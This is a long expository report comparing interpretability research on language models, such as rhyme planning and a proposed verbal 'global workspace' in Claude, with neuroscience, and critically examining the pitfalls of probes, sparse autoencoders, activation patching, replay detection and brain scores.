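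People and networks may also differ in whether they plan serially or in parallel. The model of human play examines one position at a time, and Mattar and Lengyel's review also describes the brain's planning as serial, whereas the Sokoban network extends routes for several boxes at once. Human players could probably test this on themselves by adding a box far from the others, which should slow them down if they plan one route after another but need not delay a network that works on all the routes together.

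### Were "rabbit" and "habit" alternatives?

In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate rhyme words active at the line break, and either could guide the second line. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a similar planning site in open models. A word that guides the line is a plan as Taufeeque and colleagues use the term, but that is not enough to count as search.

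To simulate its options, the model would need to represent at least part of the line each word would lead to before choosing one. The "rabbit" features did promote a comparison using "like", but the experiments do not show the model working out a "habit" line at the same time. To evaluate the options, the model would need to represent one line as better than the other, and nobody has found such a representation. The switch to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit" would also be expected if the words were two associations of unequal strength, since removing the stronger one leaves the other. On present evidence, the two words are best described as associations active at once, like the yellow, brown and green that a model activates for the colour of a banana.

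An experiment could separate the two possibilities by making one line harder to write without changing the rhyme. Researchers could tell the model not to use "a", "the" or words like "his" in the second line. "Rabbit" then becomes awkward, while "habit" still fits easily in a phrase such as "out of habit". As a control, they could apply the same rule to the third line instead. If the features for "habit" strengthened relative to those for "rabbit" at the first line break only when the rule covered the second line, the model would be taking account of what choosing each word would lead to. Researchers could then try to find and suppress the features that carried this information. If "rabbit" regained its lead, the model would have been comparing the two endings by their consequences.

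## Does Claude have something like the brain's global workspace?

Recall and planning, which this report has so far treated separately, may have something in common in Claude. The J-lens picked out both the unspoken "spider" in the question about legs and the rhyme "fight" before Claude wrote it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that the same kind of representation also determines what Claude can say about its own activity. It compares the J-space with the global workspace, a structure that, according to one theory, makes information conscious in the human brain.

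### The theory and the claim

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It starts from the fact that most of what a brain does never becomes conscious. Specialised processors recognise faces, parse sentences and maintain posture in parallel and largely independently. According to the theory, a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that sends it to all the processors. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind or use it in an unfamiliar task.

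In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe the version of the global workspace they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. It consists of neurons with long fibres that connect distant parts of the cortex, most densely in prefrontal, parietal and temporal areas. When a person consciously sees something, activity in this network rises suddenly after about a quarter of a second and sustains itself. A stimulus just too weak to notice produces only a brief local response. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes produces one response and sometimes the other, with little in between. This all-or-none response is called ignition. The workspace has two other signatures, broadcast and limited capacity. Broadcast means that many processors can use the same content. Limited capacity explains why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see someone in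 a gorilla suit.

Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has something like the global workspace in function, not in anatomy. They used the J-lens to find representations that Claude could put into words. They then tested whether these representations respond to instructions, carry the intermediate steps of reasoning, serve many operations and play no part in routine processing. The lens guarantees only that the representations affect words, so they could have failed these tests.

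### Reporting a thought and holding one

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector, Claude answered "Rugby". This is unsurprising, because the lens finds vectors that make the model output particular words.

For a better test, the researchers found representations of concepts without using the lens, then split each one in two, as they did with bridges. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this part put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest at the same strength did so in 5%.

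Instructions can also change what the J-space contains. The researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. When Claude was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although Claude wrote only the sentence. This control is imperfect. When Claude was told not to think about a concept, the concept appeared in the J-space about as often as when it was merely mentioned. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

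### Spanish text and the width of a line

Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks depend on these representations by giving Claude a Spanish passage that never named its language. They swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and compared the effects on several tasks.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
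| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The same pattern held across eight passages. The name of the language was about equally readable in every task, so only the intervention showed in which tasks it mattered. However, the researchers made the swap across the question's tokens, so Claude may still have been able to take the language from the passage itself when it continued the text.

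A second experiment used Claude's ability to keep track of how many characters a line contains, which lets it break lines at a consistent width. While Claude continued a text, no number words appeared in the J-lens. The researchers then edited every position to turn any count in the forties into one in the sixties, but this did not move the line break. When they asked for the length of the line, number words appeared at 20 positions and Claude answered "46", or "65" after the edit. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the edit changed the answer from "F" to "S". Eleven passages gave similar results.

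No number words were present during the continuation, so the edit had almost nothing to swap, and its failure is weak evidence. The absence of number words is more informative, because Claude was still using an accurate count. The J-lens could not read that count, which appeared as words only when a question required it.

### From France to China

A workspace should make the same content available for many purposes. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took prompts about different facts, such as France's capital, language and continent, and made the same change in each, replacing the model's representation of France with that of China. If the later parts of the model all use the same representation, the model should answer every prompt as if it were about China.

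They did this for 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The expected answer came first in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

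Numbers can pass through the J-space in other circumstances. In the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, replacing the intermediate result 21 with 63 made Claude's top answer 133 (63 * 2 + 7). Replacing the next intermediate result, 42, with 63 made it 70 (63 + 7). Claude therefore used the same number in two different calculations, depending on which step it replaced. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. The evidence of broadcast is good for some content, but a 40% success rate across the whole set is far from global.

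### What Claude can do without the J-space

The swaps changed one concept at a time. To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept any vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens. They then compared the altered model's results on 14 tasks with those of the intact Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5.

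| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the normal score, even with the heaviest ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions; finding the odd one out; extracting an answer from a text; judging sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions; trivia; analogies; translation; summaries; decoding a Caesar cipher; sonnets |
| Much less damage when the model wrote out its steps | School mathematics problems, with and without written steps |

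The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero. The mathematics results suggest that the model doesn't need to hold intermediate steps in the J-space when it writes them into the text.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the spared tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible, but the two groups also differ in the kind of answer they require. Most of the spared tasks let the model choose between options or copy from the given text. The impaired ones generally require it to write its own answer, and sparing the most likely next tokens may not protect words it needs a little later. The model did worse on trivia questions, which seldom require several steps of reasoning, but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Asking the same trivia questions as multiple choice would show how much of the damage comes from the format.

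### Where the comparison with the brain is weakest

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment on a draft, and several of the paper's experiments came out of their exchange. They call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They accept several parallels with the brain's global workspace, including that Claude can report the contents of the J-space, that many later computations can use those contents, and that routine processing largely bypasses them. They also think it important that this arrangement emerged in training without being designed. But they had doubts about how far the resemblance goes.

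One concerned ignition, which the first draft did not demonstrate. Gurnee and colleagues responded by feeding Claude blends of two country names, in gradually changing proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. For the most ambiguous blends, the J-space had settled on one country in most trials by about halfway through the model, when much of the activity outside the J-space had not settled.

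This is the threshold effect that Dehaene and Naccache had asked for. The main measurement did not use the J-lens. The effect is weaker evidence of a workspace than it may appear, because activity outside the J-space also became all-or-none a few layers later. Any network that has to treat France and China differently might separate a blend of the two this way. In the brain, ignition also strengthens activity in the areas that first processed the stimulus, but a single forward pass cannot send anything back to earlier layers. Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition only partly demonstrated. They suggest showing a model images of increasing contrast to test whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

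Another difficulty was that the J-space typically has about 25 active vectors at a time, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the 25 were facets of the same idea, and further tests supported this. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those read so far were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 were present after the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. Claude was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the list. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

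The researchers also looked for interference between two tasks. Claude held two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, at the same token about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the answer to a sum shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. Adding the concept also reduced how often the answer appeared anywhere in the response, from 95% to 72%. This competition seems milder than in people. Attention also lets Claude go back to what it represented at earlier tokens, while a person has no such complete record of the last few minutes.

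The objection that Claude lacks recurrence is harder to answer with an experiment. Loops between brain areas sustain the human workspace, and the brain stays active even without outside stimulation. This spontaneous activity changes in sleep and under anaesthesia, and Claude has no equivalent. Gurnee and colleagues reply that the model's depth and the text it writes can partly replace a loop, and Dehaene and Naccache accept that both may narrow the difference.

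They also stress that Claude has no body that could give it pleasure or pain, and no lasting episodic memory, because conversations do not change its long-term connections. They therefore doubt that it has any sense of continuing over time. No added analysis addresses these differences, though they matter more to what kind of self Claude might have than to whether it broadcasts information.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed further tests borrowed from research on people. In one, the first word of a sequence determines the last (for example, "violin" always leads to "river"), and the number of words between them varies. Preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space harms prediction of the last word when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent. Similarly, in conditioning, people can learn unconsciously that one stimulus predicts another if the two overlap in time, but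 they seem to need awareness when a second or two separates them.

### Does a lens made of words find only words?

The J-lens can name a concept only if the model has a single token for it, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Because the lens is built from effects on words, it might also make Claude's workspace look verbal regardless of what the workspace contains.

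Gurnee and colleagues partly address this by starting from representations they found without the lens, as in the test with the 59% and 5% success rates. If the lens missed most of what mattered, the remainder should have had more effect. They also built vectors for about 12,700 common words, including multi-token words, from passages in which each word would come next. Swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But these tests also measured effects on words, so they would not detect content that Claude uses flexibly for purposes other than choosing what to say.

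The best answer comes from a test that Dehaene and Naccache suggested. Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country it described or a different one. After the researchers removed the vector for "France" from the early part of the J-space, Claude could still name France when asked for the country described, but when asked for a different one, it answered "France" about five times as often as before. The lens had selected this vector because it tends to make the model say "France". Since removing it made the model say "France" more often in the second task, the vector must do more than promote that word.

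In the line-width experiment, the count may have appeared as number words simply because Claude was translating it for an answer in words, not because flexible use requires the J-space. The question about the first letter doesn't rule this out, because finding the first letter of "forty-six" requires the word. Researchers could instead ask whether one line is longer than another, which requires both counts but no number words. If number words still appeared, and swapping them changed the answer, the workspace account would be more convincing.

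Alternatively, Claude's workspace may really be verbal. Claude can act only by producing tokens, so representations close to words may be the most convenient format for sharing results within the model. People can also keep a picture or an intended movement in mind. Gurnee and colleagues predict that a model able to generate images could develop a visual part of its workspace, and checking this would be a good test of the explanation.

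### A set, a stream or a workspace

Anthropic published two other invited commentaries alongside Dehaene and Naccache's in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of them, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims. The first is that Claude has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control which representations enter and what effects they have. The third is that this stream is a workspace in the full sense, connecting specialised modules and sending the same information to all of them.

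Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a set, suggestive evidence for a stream, and inconclusive evidence for a full workspace. Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the rest of Claude consists of separate modules, and without modules it is unclear what "global" broadcast would mean.

The paper contains structural evidence of broadcast. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads, about 1% of those in these layers, copies J-lens vectors between tokens especially faithfully. Switching off these heads reduced how often Claude reported a concept that the researchers had injected into its activity from 54% of trials to 9%, but changed its top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions. Butlin and colleagues point out that the J-lens selects vectors with large effects, so their wide influence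 may partly reflect that selection.

A useful next step would be to switch off the same heads during two-hop questions and rhyming couplets. If recall, planning and report all got worse, they would share a mechanism as well as a format. If only report got worse, the J-space might be a set of similar-looking representations that different circuits use for different purposes.

Neel Nanda, who wrote the other commentary, replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are unlikely to depend on something peculiar to Claude. However, on some of the two-hop prompts Nanda examined, swapping the bridge and swapping the answer were about equally effective, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 the bridge swap generally took effect earlier.

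Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results but takes no firm view on whether it resembles a global workspace. A model that computes in several steps has to store intermediate results somewhere, and if many circuits need the same result, it is efficient to store it in a consistent format. This would explain much of the evidence without appealing to consciousness. This explanation is compatible with workspace theory, which also holds that sharing information is useful, but it makes shared representations weak evidence for the theory's more specific claims about ignition and competition.

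### Access and experience

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, action and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be in a mental state. All the experiments on the J-space concern access consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

Sonnet 4.5 normally describes its stream of consciousness in the language of sensation and feeling. In one experiment, the researchers removed the most active J-space contents from some of the middle layers. The model still wrote fluently, but its descriptions became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when it described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. That imaginary person had no experience to remove, so the change in Claude's self-descriptions is not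 evidence that the ablation removed any experience of Claude's. The ablation seems to have made the model less likely to write about experience in general.

Theories disagree about whether access is enough for experience. Dehaene and Naccache hold that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, and that the apparent mystery of felt experience will fade as researchers explain how the brain processes conscious information. On that view, Claude already has many of the ingredients of some degree of consciousness. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the internals of language models, but remain highly uncertain about felt experience.

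Their main reason is that neuroscientists developed workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. Such comparisons show what differs between the two states but miss what both share, including living cells, a body to regulate and a constantly active brain. If experience requires any of these, a workspace could make the difference between the two states in a person and still not be enough for experience in Claude.

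## Which resemblances come from the methods of analysis?

Because the J-lens works through words, it may make Claude's workspace look more verbal than it is. Other methods in both fields can mislead in similar ways. Comparisons are especially prone to this problem, because a method that finds the same pattern in almost any complex system will find it in both a model and a brain.

### A chip that looked like a brain

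In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that was used in early home computers and games consoles and that engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they could observe the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

They first disabled one transistor at a time, the equivalent of a very precise lesion. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and for another 1,565 it made no difference. Some of the others stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, though the result might suggest that the chip has transistors for Donkey Kong.

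Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a neuron's might, although they had no direct role in setting that brightness. Activity averaged over parts of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring how parts of the chip influence one another found some real connections and missed others.

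The chip resembled a brain in its tuning, rhythms and response to damage, although the two work very differently. Similar results from such methods are therefore weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

The test put lesioning at a disadvantage, because starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also didn't try the swaps that researchers use on language models. Suppose the chip is adding 3 and 4, and a researcher replaces the stored 4 with a 5 from another run. If the chip then gives 8, the researcher has learned what that part stores and how the chip uses it.

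### Two hundred coin tosses

A probe can succeed even when its labels mean nothing. Suppose a researcher records a model's activity for 200 cities, each as a vector of 4,000 numbers, and labels each city 1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Let $X$ be the table of activity, with 200 rows and 4,000 columns, and let $y$ be the list of labels. A linear probe fits the labels perfectly if it has weights $w$ such that $Xw = y$. That is 200 equations with 4,000 unknowns. Unless one city's vector happens to be an exact combination of the others, a solution always exists, for example

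$$w = X^{T}(XX^{T})^{-1}y$$

Multiplying this by $X$ gives back $y$, whatever the labels are. The probe will therefore separate cities in Texas from the rest with 100% accuracy on its training data, but it will also fit the coin tosses perfectly. Brain decoding has the same problem, because a scan can contain many thousands of voxels and an experiment may have only a few hundred trials. A researcher who relied on training accuracy could conclude that a model and a brain both represent Texas when neither does.

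Testing the probe on new items exposes the problem, since accuracy on the coin tosses will fall to about 50%. But if "Dallas" appears in one sentence during training and another during testing, the probe can succeed by recognising Dallas, so the researcher needs to hold out whole cities.

Reporting only the best of many results can also make chance look like a finding. With 50 new cities, a probe that performs at chance will get at least 30 right about 10% of the time. If a researcher tests 32 such probes, one per layer, the best will reach that score about 97% of the time if the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, though still well above 10%. Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels would show how well the best layer scores by chance.

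*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a famous error in brain imaging. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, probes, feature-finding methods and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

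Even a probe that passes these tests may detect information that the system hardly uses, such as the rhyme at the line break in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few features at a time. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They asked another language model to describe when each feature was active, then tested whether the description helped it pick out examples where the feature's activity was marked correctly. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores.

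A network with random weights can contain interpretable features because its input already has structure. The network gives the word "Texas" the same vector each time, and later layers preserve some of that consistency, so an autoencoder may find a Texas feature even though the network has learned nothing about Texas. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

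If researchers found a Texas feature in a model and a Texas pattern in the brain of someone reading the word "Texas", the match might reflect only the word itself. This can't explain the Dallas result, because the prompt doesn't contain "Texas" and a random network wouldn't be expected to link Dallas to Texas. Questions that depend on an unstated intermediate step are therefore better than ordinary text for comparing models with people.

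The random networks also differed from the trained ones in a way that the scores did not reflect. Their features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Some methods do distinguish trained networks from random ones. For example, a probe predicted the player's second move far better from Leela's chess network than from an untrained copy.

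Even in a trained model, an autoencoder may not find the units that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activity made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. But three types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all very common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

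Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts fixed at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while normal autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. The comparison slightly favors the random versions, because in the one that kept features close to random directions, about a third of each direction (measured by squared length) could still change. Even so, researchers can evidently name a feature and use it to edit a model without having found one of the model's own units.

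Researchers usually name features after human concepts. If they divide both a model and a brain into "Texas", "capital" and "Austin", the two will look as if they have the same parts. A good check is to repeat the experiment with a different way of finding the concept. The bridge swaps in Claude pass this check fairly well, since they worked whether the concept was found using features or averages over many prompts.

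### Graphs that make sense

Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the quarter or so of prompts that gave satisfying attribution graphs, and they call these examples a biased sample. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The selection matters because people are likely to find a graph satisfying when they can follow its steps. If the model reasoned in human-like steps on only a quarter of prompts, the published graphs could look the same as if it always did. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to choose prompts in advance and report every result, including the graphs they couldn't interpret.

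Simplifications in the graphs can also make the reasoning look tidier than it is:

- The error terms have no interpretation, so part of a route can pass through them without anyone knowing what it does.
- Because the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, they can show what moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word. In the couplet that ended in "laid", the decision to look back at "stayed" was the most important step.
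- Grouping features by hand can turn several loosely related ones into a single step called "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. That doesn't make the groups real units in the model. The method also guarantees some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions, because it fixes activity up to a chosen layer in a way that forces certain predicted effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, so the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is better evidence than the weakening of the Texas features when the researchers inhibited Dallas.

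The strength of an intervention matters too. Setting features to a negative multiple of their usual values, as Lindsey and colleagues did, may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Stimulating the motor cortex can make a person's hand move, but this doesn't mean the person was about to move it. A useful check is to use only strengths within the model's ordinary range and compare the result with random changes of the same size.

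Neuroscientists have their own problem with labels, called reverse inference: concluding from activity in a brain region that a person was using a particular mental process. Suppose the hippocampus were active in 80% of tasks that require people to link memories and 50% of tasks that don't. If both kinds of task were equally common, seeing it active would raise the probability that a task required linking from 50% to only 62%:

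$$P(\text{linking}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.5\times0.5}\approx0.62$$

A "recall" feature in a model and an active "memory area" in a brain could seem to match only because of their labels. Researchers can guard against this by checking what else activates each one and by looking for the specific content the theory predicts. Barron and colleagues looked for such content when they linked correct inferences to activity for the matching visual cue, and not just to a more active hippocampus.

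### When a part does more than the whole

Much of the evidence for bridges and plans comes from swapping part of a model's activity. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can succeed by activating a route the model wasn't using.

Their argument works even if the model's state has only two numbers. Suppose the first number differs between a prompt about Texas and one about California, but no later part of the model uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. The state is $h_T = (-1, 0)$ for Texas and $h_C = (1, 0)$ for California. Copying the whole California state into the Texas prompt changes only the first number, so the model still answers "Austin".

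Now suppose a researcher swaps only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_T + (v\cdot h_C - v\cdot h_T)\,v = (-1,0)+(1,1) = (0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model answers "Sacramento". The researcher has combined a difference that the model ignores with a control that it wasn't using, so the diagonal only appears to carry the model's representation of the state. Such a false result could make a model seem to have a separate, reusable bridge like the one a person recalls.

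Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in the MLP layers of real models, in a task about names and in factual recall. They consider swaps in the residual stream less vulnerable. They also found one direction that they believe is genuine, based on earlier evidence about the circuit and further tests of how the model used it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that this definition of an illusion also rules out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the examples of illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

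Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest checking the swap by comparing it with copying the whole state. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can do more than the whole only if the rest changes the answer in the opposite direction. In the example, swapping along the diagonal raises the second number by 1 and swapping along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers it by 1, so together they have no effect.

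A method of analysis often produces part of the effect it is used to measure. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to change the model's verdict on a film review, and swapping it moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state just before the output. Across 14 models, most of this excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, so the training method had produced much of the apparent effect.

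The swaps of Texas and "spider" are less vulnerable because nobody trained those vectors to produce the new answers. But some swaps used several times the natural strength, and J-lens vectors are derived from effects on words. Copying the whole state would therefore still be a useful comparison. Such copying can also reveal the opposite error, as it did when J-lens swaps failed on Gemma's antonym and translation tasks.

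### Missing replay and false replay

Human studies of replay often use temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM). Researchers train a classifier for each picture to recognise the brain activity that accompanies it. They then apply the classifiers to a later recording and test whether signs of one picture tend to come before signs of the next by a fixed interval.

In *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, Kern, Nagel and colleagues had participants learn links between ten pictures and then rest for eight minutes. They found no replay in the 21 people they analysed. To test whether TDLM could have detected it, they added artificial replay, made from each person's own brain patterns, to recordings of the same people at rest before they had seen any pictures.

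The method detected this replay only at about 80 added events a minute, or 130 by a stricter standard. Recordings from electrodes inside human brains suggest that ripples, the bursts of hippocampal activity that often accompany replay, occur only about 1.5 to 4 times a minute at rest. The comparison is rough because MEG may pick up replay elsewhere in the brain and replay can come in clusters. Still, if such a study finds no replay during a long rest, that is weak evidence that none occurred. Looking only at a short period when replay is likely, such as the moments before a choice, should work better.

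Earlier tests had made the method look more sensitive. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* added sequences to artificial recordings, and Kern and colleagues report that its sample code used 2,000 events a minute. In their own fully artificial test, about 13 events a minute were enough for detection. The artificial patterns were easier to tell apart than real ones, and the background lacked most of the brain's rhythms.

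These rhythms may also create false sequences. Suppose the outputs of two picture classifiers rise and fall ten times a second, with one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. One picture will then seem to come back 25 milliseconds before the other, even if the person isn't thinking of either. Kern and colleagues saw fluctuations, though not significant ones, even in recordings made before learning. Such recordings are a useful control because they can't contain replay of something the person hasn't learned yet.

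Recordings of single cells in rodents have a related problem. Researchers decide whether a sequence is real by comparing it with shuffled versions of the data. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* explains that place cells often fire in bursts, so a shuffle that treats every spike as independent can produce too many false positives. *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay* found that shuffling the data in time did the most to reduce spurious findings in tests of whether place cells and grid cells replay together.

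In language models too, the order in which items become readable may differ from the order in which they appear. If a lens detects countries more easily than capitals, the country will seem to come first even when both appear in the same layer. A classifier of brain activity could produce the same error if it recognises one picture better than another. A model and a brain could therefore appear to take the same steps because both instruments detect the same kind of item more easily. Comparing the depths at which two swaps take effect, as Gurnee and colleagues did in Sonnet 4.5, largely avoids this error.

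### What a brain score measures

A brain score is a more direct comparison. Researchers give a model and a person the same text, then use the model's activity to predict the person's. Let $X$ be the model's activity, with one row for each moment, and let $y$ be the activity of one voxel. Researchers find weights $w$ on one part of the recording and test them on the rest:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{corr}(y_{\text{test}},\,X_{\text{test}}w)$$

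Researchers often divide a model's score by the highest score the noise in the recording allows. A high score means that some weighted sum of the model's activity tracks the voxel's response. Many properties of a text could produce this match, including sentence length.

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three datasets from an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, who had reported that GPT-2 XL, an early language model, explained all the explainable variance in one of the datasets. The 2021 study had randomly split the recordings into training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage could be in both. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a model can predict it well just by treating neighbouring sentences as similar.

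To measure this effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no language. It gave similar vectors to sentences that were close together in the same passage and unrelated vectors to sentences in different passages. With the random division, the baseline did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. It accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one dataset, more than half in another and nearly all in the third.

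When the researchers tested on whole passages, sentences or stories left out of training, the baseline scored zero, and GPT-2 XL did worse than before but still beat the baseline. In two of the three datasets, the layers that had predicted brain activity best now tended to predict it worst, so the earlier method could also have created a false match between particular layers and the brain.

Untrained models had also scored surprisingly well, which some researchers took as a sign that the transformer's design is brain-like. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi and Hadidi, 2024) traced this result to sentence length and position. The 2026 analysis also found that simple variables, mainly position and word rate, fully explained the untrained models' scores.

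In these three datasets, models that use context still predicted brain activity better than fixed word vectors. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage of this kind in people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. They averaged activity across each brain region, which may have hidden finer differences. The models' prediction scores also changed little from layer to layer, which counts against the idea that successive layers match successive stages of processing in the brain.

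Guo and colleagues used recordings from the same project to study the effect of training data. LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English, reached 85% of the highest possible score for English listeners but only 50% for Chinese listeners. Baichuan2-7B, which has a matching design but was trained on much more Chinese, reached 59% for English listeners and 85% for Chinese listeners. The more natural explanation is that each model represents its stronger language more accurately, rather than that LLaMA shares a mechanism with English speakers but not with Chinese speakers.

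*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports 146 comparisons between language models and brain activity. To pass, a model had to predict brain activity better than strict controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, and come close to the reliability of the brain recordings. Removing a proposed mechanism from the model also had to make the matching predictions worse. Although none of the comparisons passed, the tests did detect signals that Jia knew to be present.

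Only 35 of the 414 prediction tests in this analysis produced a positive score before the strict controls, so the models were already predicting very little. The result therefore doesn't show whether the more successful predictions in other studies would still succeed under the same controls.

### The defence of brain scores

Some predictions from these comparisons survive careful testing. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many studies avoid the errors their paper describes. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Tuckute and colleagues that used a language model to find sentences that would increase or reduce activity in people's language areas. The sentences had the intended effects, and a baseline that uses only a sentence's position could not have achieved this. But the researchers changed only what people read and did not intervene in how their brains processed it. Guo and colleagues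 regard the experiment as evidence of shared representations and leave claims about shared algorithms to future work.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to be worse at predicting brain activity but about as good at predicting words. As a control, they trained other copies in the same way but with the brain images in the wrong order. On more than 200 language tests, the models made worse at predicting brain activity generally did worse than the controls, especially on meaning and grammar. The results for GPT-2 were weaker and less consistent.

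This is good evidence that information useful for predicting brain activity is also useful for language, but it doesn't show that models and brains use that information in the same way. Brains respond to meaning and grammar, so removing whatever predicts their activity probably removes some of both from the model. Images in the wrong order have little systematic relation to the text, so the control models probably lost less linguistic information. A stricter control would remove the same amount of linguistic information, chosen without using brain recordings.

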